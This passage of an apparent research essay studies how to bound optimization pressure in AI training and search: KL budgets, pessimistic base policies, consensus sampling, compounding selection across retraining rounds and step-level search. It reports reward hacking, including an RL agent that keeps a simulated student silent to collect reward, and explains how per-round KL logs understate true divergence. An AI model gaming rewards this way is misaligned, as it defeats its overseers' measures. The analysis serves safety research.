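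Switching to silence increased the total reward because an empty reply earns 0.5 and empty turns are short, so many of them fit into an episode. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which let it fit in more rewards. The 10-nat agent didn't have enough KL budget to change the spacing and couldn't reliably keep the student silent, but it used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy.

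GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also estimate how far the agent moved from real teachers. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, an agent that always behaves in a way found in fewer than one in 22,000 training conversations diverges by more than 10 nats from the process that produced them. They think it implausible that teachers in the data respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often, so they guess that the agent exceeded its KL budget relative to real teachers' behaviour.

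That guess is weaker for the 10-nat agent, which succeeded only moderately. Falling silent in half of all episodes requires more than 10 nats of divergence only if silence occurs in fewer than about one in two billion conversations. Web text also contains broken transcripts with empty turns, which would make silence more common in the training data than in real lessons.

Cohen and colleagues say their experiment confirms that a predictor assigns noticeable probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators wouldn't show, and that an agent can amplify that behaviour. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, so the experiment doesn't confirm that nearly optimal policies are simple *because* they are nearly optimal, which the theorem requires. The agent also switched behaviour early in an ordinary conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented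 event. It is good evidence that a one-time KL divergence from the base policy can produce a lasting change of behaviour, but it comes from one small model and one task.

### Measuring divergence at several levels

A person reading the silent transcripts would see the problem at once, although the predictor assigns unremarkable probabilities to most of the individual tokens. One commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, suspects that a KL term mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to gaming the reward. The post adds that we would rather limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions. Both views are intuitions, but the experiment's results are consistent with them.

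This suggests measuring divergence at several levels of description, from single tokens up to a short summary of the episode. A summary such as "the teacher ignores the student throughout" might be far more unusual than any of the tokens. Using several levels is an idea from image recognition, where combining views of an image at several resolutions makes it harder for an attacker to fool a classifier with changes too small to notice.

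Applying the same summarizer to the agent's episodes and the predictor's cannot increase the KL divergence between them. A 20-nat limit on the tokens therefore implies a 20-nat limit on the summaries, so checking the summaries against the same limit is redundant.

A stricter limit on summaries would add some protection. If the predictor produces a certain summary once in a billion episodes, an agent with a 1-nat limit can produce it at most about 6% of the time, compared with 97% under a 20-nat limit. The designer could also compare the agent's summaries with those of real human episodes instead of the predictor's. But a model trained on human summaries would still have to assign some probability to simple summaries it has never seen. Experiments would have to show whether it assigns them less probability than a token predictor does, and whether good but unusual work also gets an unusual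 summary.

### A pessimistic base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with one that deliberately underestimates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed it for an imitator that learns on the job from a demonstrator. It works as follows:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep every candidate whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it.
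3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
4. Use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator what to do.

Suppose there are three candidates, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and three possible actions.

| | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate | Bayesian average | Pessimistic, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Pessimistic, $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
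| Action A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Action B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Action C | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.2 | 1 |

The Bayesian average gives action C a probability of 0.1, which an optimizing agent could amplify. The pessimistic policy rules C out because, under the most likely candidate, the demonstrator never does it. With the smaller $\alpha$, the third candidate is also included, and the candidates differ so much that the policy always asks for help.

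If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the demonstrator always stays among the kept candidates. While this holds, the pessimistic policy never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The ratio of the agent's probability to the pessimistic policy's is therefore at least as large as its ratio to the demonstrator's, so an agent that keeps within a KL budget from the pessimistic policy also keeps within that budget from the demonstrator. The same is true of maximum divergence, so this would restore the original cost bound, with the demonstrator's own hidden cost on the right-hand side.

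An agent that never asks for help uses up some of its KL budget at every step where the candidates disagree. If the pessimistic probabilities add up to 0.8, acting uses at least 0.22 nats per step, so a 20-nat budget lasts for at most 89 such steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore want the agent to ask the demonstrator whenever it doesn't choose an action itself.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer. Over an unlimited lifetime, the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is at most

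$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. A finite sum of cubes still permits infinitely many requests. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in a million steps.

The limit is also extremely loose. In a toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator considers about half a million candidate models with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. With equal starting weights on all candidates, the limit is about $2\times10^{50}$. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client quit. This is encouraging, but the true demonstrator was one of the candidates by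 design.

A real project can't count on that, because both guarantees assume that the candidates include an exact model of the demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The designer must also set $\alpha$ well below that model's prior weight, which nobody knows. If $\alpha$ is too small, the agent constantly asks for help.

The main obstacle is computation, because nobody knows how to find or reliably approximate the lowest probability over all the plausible programs. Cohen and colleagues consider using a group of trained models instead, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They therefore have no experiments with a pessimistic base policy. They also concede that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit superhuman performance, and aim for an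 agent that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, analyse a related method that is computable. Like the method of Cohen and colleagues, it uses low probabilities from some models to block outputs that another model rates as likely. The designer has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The sampler picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections it returns nothing.

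With three models and $s = 2$, the sampler always accepts an output if all three models give it a probability of 2%. If one model gives it 6% and the other two give it 0.01% each, the sampler accepts it about 0.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, for any definition of unsafe.

This guarantee requires models that are safe for separate reasons, but not an exact model of a demonstrator. If every model learned to predict similar text, all of them may give some probability to the same simple behaviour, such as a silent teacher, and the sampler wouldn't filter it out. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), some of which work on many models at once.

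The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. If an agent calls the sampler separately for each of $T$ actions, and harm can depend on the whole sequence, the factor can reach $R^T$, as with per-step quantilization at $q = 1/R$. Treating a complete plan as one output keeps the factor at $R$. But even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same text. These differences tend to multiply over a long plan, so the sampler would usually return nothing.

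## Counting selection across rounds of training

Developers often train a new model on the best outputs of the previous one. This process, called distillation, teaches the new model to produce such outputs directly, so nobody has to draw many samples and discard most of them. The developers can then select among the new model's outputs and train again. Selection multiplies across these rounds, just as it does across the steps of an episode, even though each round can look mild when developers compare it only with the model it started from.

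### What several rounds amount to

Suppose the proxy score never changes and distillation is perfect, so that each new model has exactly the distribution of the selected outputs. Let $P_0$ be the original base policy and $P_k$ the model after $k$ rounds.

One round of q-quantilization keeps only the top fraction $q$ of $P_0$ and makes each remaining output $1/q$ times as likely. A second round keeps the top fraction $q$ of what remains, which is $q^2$ of $P_0$, and makes those outputs $1/q^2$ times as likely as they were under $P_0$. After $k$ rounds, the model is the same as a single quantilizer with fraction $q^k$. Ten rounds with $q = 1/2$ therefore keep only the top 1/1,024 of $P_0$.

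When best-of-$n$ is applied twice, each second-round output is the best of $n$ first-round outputs, each of which was the best of $n$ draws from $P_0$. The second-round output is therefore the best of $n^2$ draws from $P_0$. If a single draw scores below some level with probability $u$, the best of $n$ draws does so with probability $u^n$, and the best of $n$ of those with probability $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. In general, $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^k$.

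The third case is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where training maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|P_0)$ for a reward $r$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact optimum:

$$P_1(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|P_1)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is best when $\pi = P_1$.

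Re-anchoring means replacing the original reference with an already optimized model. If the next round penalizes divergence from $P_1$ instead of $P_0$, its optimum is proportional to $P_1 e^{r/\beta}$, which is proportional to $P_0 e^{2r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the exponent is $kr/\beta$, as if the developer had trained once with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Ten re-anchored rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ reach the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

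| Each round | $k$ rounds equal one round of | Largest possible probability ratio after $k$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| q-quantilization | $q^k$-quantilization | $1/q^k$ |
| Best-of-$n$ | best-of-$n^k$ | $n^k$ |
| KL penalty $\beta$, rewards between 0 and 1 | KL penalty $\beta/k$ | $e^{k/\beta}$ |

*BOND* (2024) describes a method that deliberately uses the best-of-n case. A language model learns to match the best-of-n distribution of an anchor model, which is replaced with the current model every 1,000 steps. With $n = 2$ or $n = 4$, rewards kept rising. Runs that imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of a fixed model levelled off, sooner for smaller $n$. The moving-anchor runs had essentially the same trade-off between reward and divergence from the original model as the single-round runs. A small $n$ therefore reduced the sampling needed but didn't make the total selection milder.

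A designer who will accept a total factor of 100 can use best-of-4 for three rounds or best-of-2 for six, since both give a factor of 64. If each round also selects at every step of an episode, the exponents multiply. Per-step quantilization at $q = 0.5$ over 10 steps allows a factor of 1,024 after one round and about a billion after three.

### Why the KL divergences of the rounds don't add up

Suppose a developer runs five rounds of best-of-4 and records each new model's KL divergence from the one before. Every round adds $\ln 4 - \tfrac34 = 0.64$ nats, so the recorded divergences sum to 3.18 nats. But the final model is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original model, and its KL divergence from the original is 5.93 nats.

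| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Sum of the rounds' KL divergences | True KL divergence from the original | Sum of the maximum divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 2.55 | 4.55 | 5.55 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 6.93 |

Best-of-64 has a true divergence of about 3.18 nats, so someone who trusted the log would expect hidden cost to rise by a factor of at most 64, when the real limit is 1,024.

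The error comes from averaging over the wrong outputs. For two rounds, the exact relation is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\|P_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\|P_1) + \mathbb{E}_{P_2}\left[\ln\frac{P_1}{P_0}\right].$$

The last term averages the first round's log ratio over the second model's outputs, whereas the value logged during the first round is an average over the first model's outputs. When both rounds favour the same outputs, the second model produces more of those whose probability the first round increased most. In the example, nearly all of the fifth model's outputs rank so high that the first round made them almost four times as likely. The first round contributes 1.38 nats over these outputs, compared with the 0.64 logged during that round.

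Maximum divergences don't have this problem, because a maximum covers every output, regardless of which model produces it. If each of two rounds makes no output more than 4 times as likely as it was before that round, then no output can end up more than 16 times as likely as it was originally. The logarithms of these limits add, so their sum is at least the total maximum divergence and may exceed it.

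Replacing the average in the last term by the largest value it could take gives a mixed inequality:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\|P_0) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\|P_1) + D_{\max}(P_1\|P_0),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the maximum divergence. Over more rounds, only the newest one may enter as a KL divergence, and all the earlier ones have to enter as maximum divergences. For the five rounds of best-of-4 this gives $0.64 + 4 \times 1.39 = 6.18$ nats, slightly above the true 5.93.

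Adding KL divergences across rounds is a mistake in general, but someone who tests the method on quantilizers may not notice. A quantilizer's KL divergence equals its maximum divergence, so the KL divergences do add up over rounds of quantilization.

With KL-regularized training the error can be much larger. If $\mu_j$ is the average reward after round $j$, the log falls short of the true divergence by

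$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\mu_k - \mu_j).$$

Suppose rewards are normally distributed under $P_0$ and each round raises their average by one standard deviation without changing their spread. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Each round therefore adds 0.5 nats to the logged total, which reaches 5 nats after ten rounds, but the final model's average is ten standard deviations above that of $P_0$, a divergence of 50 nats.

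Rare acts can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the first round produces the earlier agent that commits a one-in-a-billion act 1% of the time, at 0.15 nats, and the next round raises the act's probability to 50%, at 1.61 nats. The logged total is 1.77 nats, but the real divergence is 9.67 nats. If the real divergence were 1.77 nats, the act's probability could be at most about 10%.

### The cross-entropy method

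The cross-entropy method, a long-used optimizer, works by repeated top-fraction selection. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) describe the basic scheme in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*. It starts from a distribution over proposed solutions, evaluates a sample, refocuses the distribution on a top-scoring percentage of the sample, and repeats. They call it a powerful tool for search in control problems. At 10% per round, six exact rounds would concentrate the distribution on the top millionth of the original proposals, so a developer who repeats quantilization and distillation has built something close to a standard optimizer.

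Goschin and colleagues also found that when evaluations are noisy, this scheme favours solutions with a high quantile of the score instead of a high expected score. Suppose half of the proposals are a safe option that always scores 5, and the other half are a gamble that scores 10 one time in five and otherwise 0, for an average of 2. A tenth of all evaluations then score 10, all from the gamble. Keeping the top tenth removes the safe option in a single round, and the average score falls from 3.5 to 2.

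A trading agent that learns only from its most profitable tenth of days would drift towards large bets for the same reason, because the bad days those bets also produce never enter its training data. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the expected score. It keeps luck from being mistaken for quality, but it doesn't make repeated selection mild. Even with noise, a single round still can't make any proposal more than $1/q$ times as likely.

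### Imperfect distillation

A real student model only approximates the selected outputs. It may learn too little from them and stay closer to its starting point, so that $k$ rounds apply weaker selection than $q^k$ implies. It may also lose rare but legitimate outputs because none of them appeared in the finite training set.

The dangerous error is again one that training barely penalizes, which is assigning a little probability to an output that the selected data never contained. Suppose the original policy could never produce some output, so that its probability stays at zero in the exact calculation, but a student assigns it a probability of 0.1%. If that output scores highest, three more rounds of quantilizing at $q = 0.1$ raise its probability to 1%, then 10%, then 100%.

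If we knew that each student made every output at most 10% more likely than exact distillation would, ten rounds would raise the cap on hidden cost by only a further factor of 2.6. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so for a distilled model the equivalences are estimates, not limits. The developer has to keep the original model to measure the actual divergence from it.

### Retraining on what people pick

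Repeated selection can also happen without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, and the pictures that users choose to enlarge have gone into a public dataset that later models can learn from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop. In each round, a user sees $K$ samples and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sample's reward. The next model trains on the picks.

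They show that one round multiplies any output's probability by less than $K$, so with four pictures the limit over five rounds is again 1,024. As $K$ grows, the result of $t$ rounds approaches that of a single round of KL-regularized training with a penalty of $1/t$. They also prove that the model converges on the highest-reward outputs the original model could produce, and that the variation in reward shrinks to zero.

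Ferbach and colleagues started with a generator trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others and the repeated rounds amplified this unintended preference.

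Mixing original data into every round can stop the growth. Let $c$ be the curated share of the training data, and suppose that no output is currently more than $m$ times as likely as under the original. After one more round, no output is more than $(1-c) + cKm$ times as likely. If $c < 1/K$, this limit never exceeds

$$m = \frac{1-c}{1-cK},$$

however many rounds follow. With $K = 4$, a curated share of 10% allows a factor of 1.5, 20% allows 4, and 24% allows 19. At 25% the guarantee disappears. Ferbach and colleagues state the same limit as a bound on KL divergence. Since it also caps the largest ratio, it restores the cost bound for any number of rounds. For exact quantilization, $1/q$ takes the place of $K$, so at $q = 0.1$ more than 90% of the data must be original.

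When Ferbach and colleagues mixed real and curated images two to one, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose, then levelled off. A curated share of one third meets the theorem's condition only when users choose between two samples, so mixing may help in practice well beyond where the theorem applies. But it isn't a dependable defence against hostile curators, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data is insufficient in CIFAR-10 experiments with deliberately malicious choices.

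People's preferences may also shift as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect by letting users' tastes drift towards whatever the current generator produces. Without reference data, any distinct item that starts with a large enough lead in both the generator's output and users' tastes eventually takes over completely. Which item wins depends on the starting point rather than on any fixed standard of quality. With enough reference data in each round, the system settles into the same balance wherever it starts.

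The proof requires a lot of reference data. For a moderate sharpness of choice ($\tau = 1$ in the paper's notation) and fixed preferences, the sensitivity bound guarantees a single equilibrium only if curated data makes up less than about 0.7% of the mix. This condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a training loop with two curators, the model's owner and the public. It finds that small differences between their preferences can change how the model develops over the long run, and that even well-intended curation can reduce diversity. Two filters in one round count as two selections, and their largest ratios multiply.

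### A new reward model in every round

The equivalences assumed a fixed score, but developers often collect new human judgements and train a new reward model before each round. If each round is KL-regularized with penalty $\beta$ and the rewards are $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, the final policy is proportional to $P_0\,e^{(r_1 + \cdots + r_k)/\beta}$. One round on the average reward with a penalty of $\beta/k$ would produce the same policy.

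Refreshing the reward model therefore helps with errors that differ between rounds. If four reward models have independent errors of equal size, the error in their average is half as large. An error that all four share, such as a bias toward long answers, keeps its full size, while the penalty is a quarter as strong.

The cap of $1/q^k$ for quantilization holds whatever score each round uses, since a round multiplies any output's probability by at most $1/q$. The size of the accounting error, however, may depend on how the scores are related. If the scores in five rounds of best-of-4 were unrelated, the logged 3.18 nats would be correct. Scores normally track the same goal, which brings the true figure closer to 5.93.

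Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested such a loop over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for human judges. In every round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model compared the answers. The researchers then trained a new small reward model on the comparisons and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Most configurations had eight independent runs.

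The starting point of each round made a large difference. The most robust method restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round and trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds to date. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, with diminishing gains after the third. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original kept a positive gold score even at high divergence.

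When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, divergence from the original policy compounded. The policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting policy and its final policy produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

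A restarted policy's selection count doesn't grow, because the policy has gone through only one round of selection, however many rounds it took to improve the score. Wolf and colleagues concede that restarting limits how far the policy can improve, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every design. The figure of 200 nats won't carry over to other systems, because the models were tiny by current standards and the judge was a neural network. I expect the compounding to carry over, because it follows from the arithmetic.

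### Resetting the reference during long training

Developers of reasoning models now deliberately replace the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL penalty increasingly dominates the training objective, which shrinks the updates. It therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarts the optimizer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference at regular intervals, so that the reference follows the model's progress without allowing a single large drift. Many small drifts in the same direction can still add up to a large one.

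There is a good theoretical case that resets can raise reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem where the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. A basic learning algorithm with a fixed reference, or with no penalty, still drives the probability of that response to almost zero while the average reward keeps rising. It then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A fixed penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to get near the best reward.

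With resets, the penalty in each round can be strong, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove for a simplified class of models that successive local improvements still reach the global optimum. This is useful when the reward is correct, but if the reward is a proxy score, the theorem means that a strong penalty in every round does not limit the total optimization.

Resets may have a separate benefit for safety. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks, where a small change in the output would change the score sharply. They found that resets steer training to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate, and that this improved results on a summarization task. So the path of training can matter even when the ideal end point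 is the same as for a penalty of $\beta/k$. But they acknowledge they haven't shown that their approach avoids flat regions where the reward model is wrong, and better average results don't limit rare harms.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Its results on held-out problems peaked and then fell, while the training reward continued to rise. They went back to the model at its peak and resumed training with a penalty on divergence from that model. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it by stopping nearly all learning.

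Their own method drops the penalty. It adds a correct answer from the reference model to every group of training samples and optimizes a mixture of the current model and the reference. They compared a fixed reference with one they reset every 80, 120 or 160 steps. All versions beat ordinary training, and the versions with resets reached higher accuracy than the one without.

| Model | Test | At the peak of ordinary training | After continuing with ARMOR |
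|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 37.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 37.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 28.1% | 34.5% |

Huang, Wu and colleagues used results on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, to choose which checkpoints to report. This probably inflates the reported 2024 scores, but the gains on the 2025 problems suggest a real improvement.

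Huang, Wu and colleagues measure the divergences they report from the peak model, which 140 steps of unpenalized training had already moved away from the original base model. An auditor therefore can't use these figures to determine how far the final model is from its base policy. The researchers also tried penalizing divergence from the original base model, and report that performance deteriorated rapidly. This is unsurprising, since such a penalty pulls the model back towards its weaker starting point, but it gives developers a practical reason to measure from the newer model.

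## Counting selection inside a search over reasoning steps and actions

A developer can also add selection after training, while the system works on a task. The system draws several candidate answers or actions, scores them and continues with the best. An auditor who compares the model's token probabilities with the base policy's can't see this selection, because the search happens outside the model. We have to count it from the search procedure, using how many candidates the system draws and how often it chooses among them.

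### Where each method selects

A search can only return an answer it has drawn. If the expected number of times it draws a particular answer is at most $R$ times the base policy's probability of that answer, then the search is at most $R$ times as likely as the base policy to return it, whatever scorer the search uses.

Best-of-$n$ over complete answers selects once, after a verifier (a model or program that grades answers) has scored $n$ finished answers, and the ratio is at most $n$.

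Step-level best-of-n draws $n$ candidates for each step, scores them with a process reward model (a model that grades partial work), and adds the best one to the solution. Over $T$ steps the ratio can reach $n^T$, as with per-step quantilization at $q = 1/n$.

Beam search keeps $w$ partial solutions at a time. At each step it draws $m$ continuations of each and keeps the $w$ highest-scoring results. The first step of a given solution appears, on average, at most $wm$ times as often as in a single sample, and each later step multiplies that limit by $m$. Over $T$ steps, the ratio is therefore at most $wm^T$. Beam search is the same as best-of-$w$ when $m = 1$ and step-level best-of-$m$ when $w = 1$. The beam search in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) draws four continuations per partial solution for at most 20 steps, so its limit is $w \times 4^{20}$.

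Tree search proposes steps, checks partial progress, prunes some branches, and can return to an earlier point to start new ones. It also decides how many draws each point gets. Suppose it draws $B$ steps in total and a solution has $T$ steps. Any given solution must come from some $T$ of the $B$ draws, and each choice of $T$ draws produces it with at most its base probability. The search therefore produces that solution with at most $\binom{B}{T}$ times its base probability, where $\binom{B}{T}$ is the number of ways to choose $T$ draws from $B$. A search can come close to this limit by drawing at each point until a chosen continuation appears. Some tree searches list every possible action instead of sampling. Counting draws then gives no limit, because the search can select an action even if the base policy almost never takes it.

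A retry loop samples complete answers until a checker accepts one, such as a program that passes its unit tests. If the checker accepts a share $a$ of the base policy's answers, each accepted answer becomes $1/a$ times as likely as under the base policy, exactly as in a quantilizer with $q = a$. A limit of $R$ attempts also caps this ratio at $R$. Without a limit, the loop selects most strongly on the hardest tasks, where acceptance is rarest. The average number of attempts per task is $1/a$, so a developer can get the ratio from the logs.

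Majority voting is the mildest of the common methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a system samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With many samples, the system is almost certain to return the base policy's most likely answer. An answer that the base policy gives 40% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as likely, while rare answers usually become rarer.

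### Eighty steps spent in four ways

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the developer can afford to draw 80 steps in total.

| Use of the 80 steps | General limit on the ratio | Limit here | Maximum divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four complete answers, keeping the best | $n$ | 4 | 1.4 |
| Beam search with two partial solutions and two continuations of each | $wm^T$ | about 2 million | 14.6 |
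| Best of four candidates at every step | $n^T$ | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |
| Tree search that places its draws freely | $\binom{B}{T}$ | about $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 42.7 |

Choosing the best of four complete answers gives a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats. By the chain rule, choosing the best of four at each of 20 steps allows 20 times as much, or 12.7 nats.

Suppose the base policy takes the bolder of two possible next steps half the time, and the scorer always ranks the bolder step higher. The base policy takes 20 bold steps in a row about once in a million solutions. Choosing among four complete answers raises this to at most four in a million, while choosing among four candidates at each step raises it to 27%, because at least one of the four is bold 94% of the time.

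Developers search over steps because it raises the score with little computation. If each step of a 20-step answer adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score, choosing the best of four options at every step raises the score by about 20.6 standard deviations of a single step, while choosing the best of four complete answers raises it by 4.6. To match the step-level search, a developer would have to generate around 300,000 complete answers, or six million steps instead of 80.

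The two methods are equally likely to cause harm that takes only one flawed step. Suppose 1% of the steps that the base policy proposes contain a flaw that the scorer rates highly. Both methods draw 80 steps and keep a flawed one if any appears, so both return a flawed solution 55% of the time, compared with 18% for the base policy. The methods differ when harm requires several flaws together. If it takes flaws at five particular steps, choosing among complete answers makes the harm at most four times as likely as under the base policy, while step-level selection makes it about 950 times as likely.

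### Why the real figure may be lower

The candidates may be near-duplicates. Suppose the base policy takes one standard step 95% of the time and one alternative otherwise. A scorer that always prefers the alternative can select it only when it appears among the four candidates, which happens about 19% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.12 nats per step, or 2.4 over 20 steps instead of 12.7. But the largest ratio hardly changes. A solution that takes the alternative at all 20 steps is still extremely rare, but it is about 240 billion times as likely as under the base policy.

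A developer can measure how much duplicates reduce the divergence with an estimator from Beirami and colleagues, which uses the base policy's probability of the selected output. The estimate never exceeds the usual best-of-n formula, and they conjecture that on average it is at least the true KL divergence. Summing it over the steps of a search would give a tighter total than 0.64 nats times the number of steps.

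Many steps may also barely affect the outcome. If only three of the 20 steps influence what happens, and the others don't change those three, the ratio for outcomes is at most $4^3$, or 64. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which studies coding agents, saves computation by verifying only at critical steps, which it defines as those where choosing among candidates raises expected success enough to justify the computation. Selecting at five of 20 steps lowers the limit from a trillion to 1,024. But those five steps are the ones where the choice matters most, so real influence probably falls by less than the limit does.

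A scorer that gives candidates nearly equal scores doesn't necessarily select less strongly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports verifier scores for 180 agent runs on 36 command-line tasks, with five runs per task. The median score gap was 0.049, and in 14 of the 36 tasks the gap was below 0.02. If these differences come from fresh random noise, choosing the highest score is the same as choosing at random, and the ratio is 1. If they come from a stable quirk of the scorer, such as a tendency to score long reports higher, the system selects just as strongly as before, but it selects for the quirk.

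### Searching over actions in a live environment

An agent that acts in the world can't always choose among complete trajectories. To compare four, it has to carry out all four, and discarding three afterwards doesn't undo their effects, such as deleted files or sent emails. If every attempt runs in the live environment, the total expected harm is four times the base policy's, even if the agent selects one at random. Whole-trajectory selection therefore requires a sandbox or a reliable simulation.

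Candidates for a single action are easier to handle, because the agent can compare them before it carries one out. *Mid-Harness* (2026) studies this approach for agents that work in a command-line terminal, using the same model to propose actions and to verify them. The approach is practical when actions are irreversible, but the limit again grows exponentially with the number of actions. For a terminal session of 100 commands with two candidates each, the limit is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

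### Separating the scorer's errors from the amount of selection

In 2022, Gao and colleagues established the standard experiment on over-optimization, which uses a gold reward model in place of human judges. Wolf and colleagues later used one too. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the gold score typically rises and then falls. In 2024, Snell and colleagues studied how best to use computation at run time, including for search guided by a verifier.

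*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* tested best-of-n at $n = 8{,}192$ with each of four reward models, of increasing size, as the scorer. The base policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems. The last column is for a more cautious selection rule from the same paper.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
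|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Every row of the best-of-8,192 column uses the same amount of selection, so the difference between losing 5.6% and gaining 13.1% comes from the scorer.

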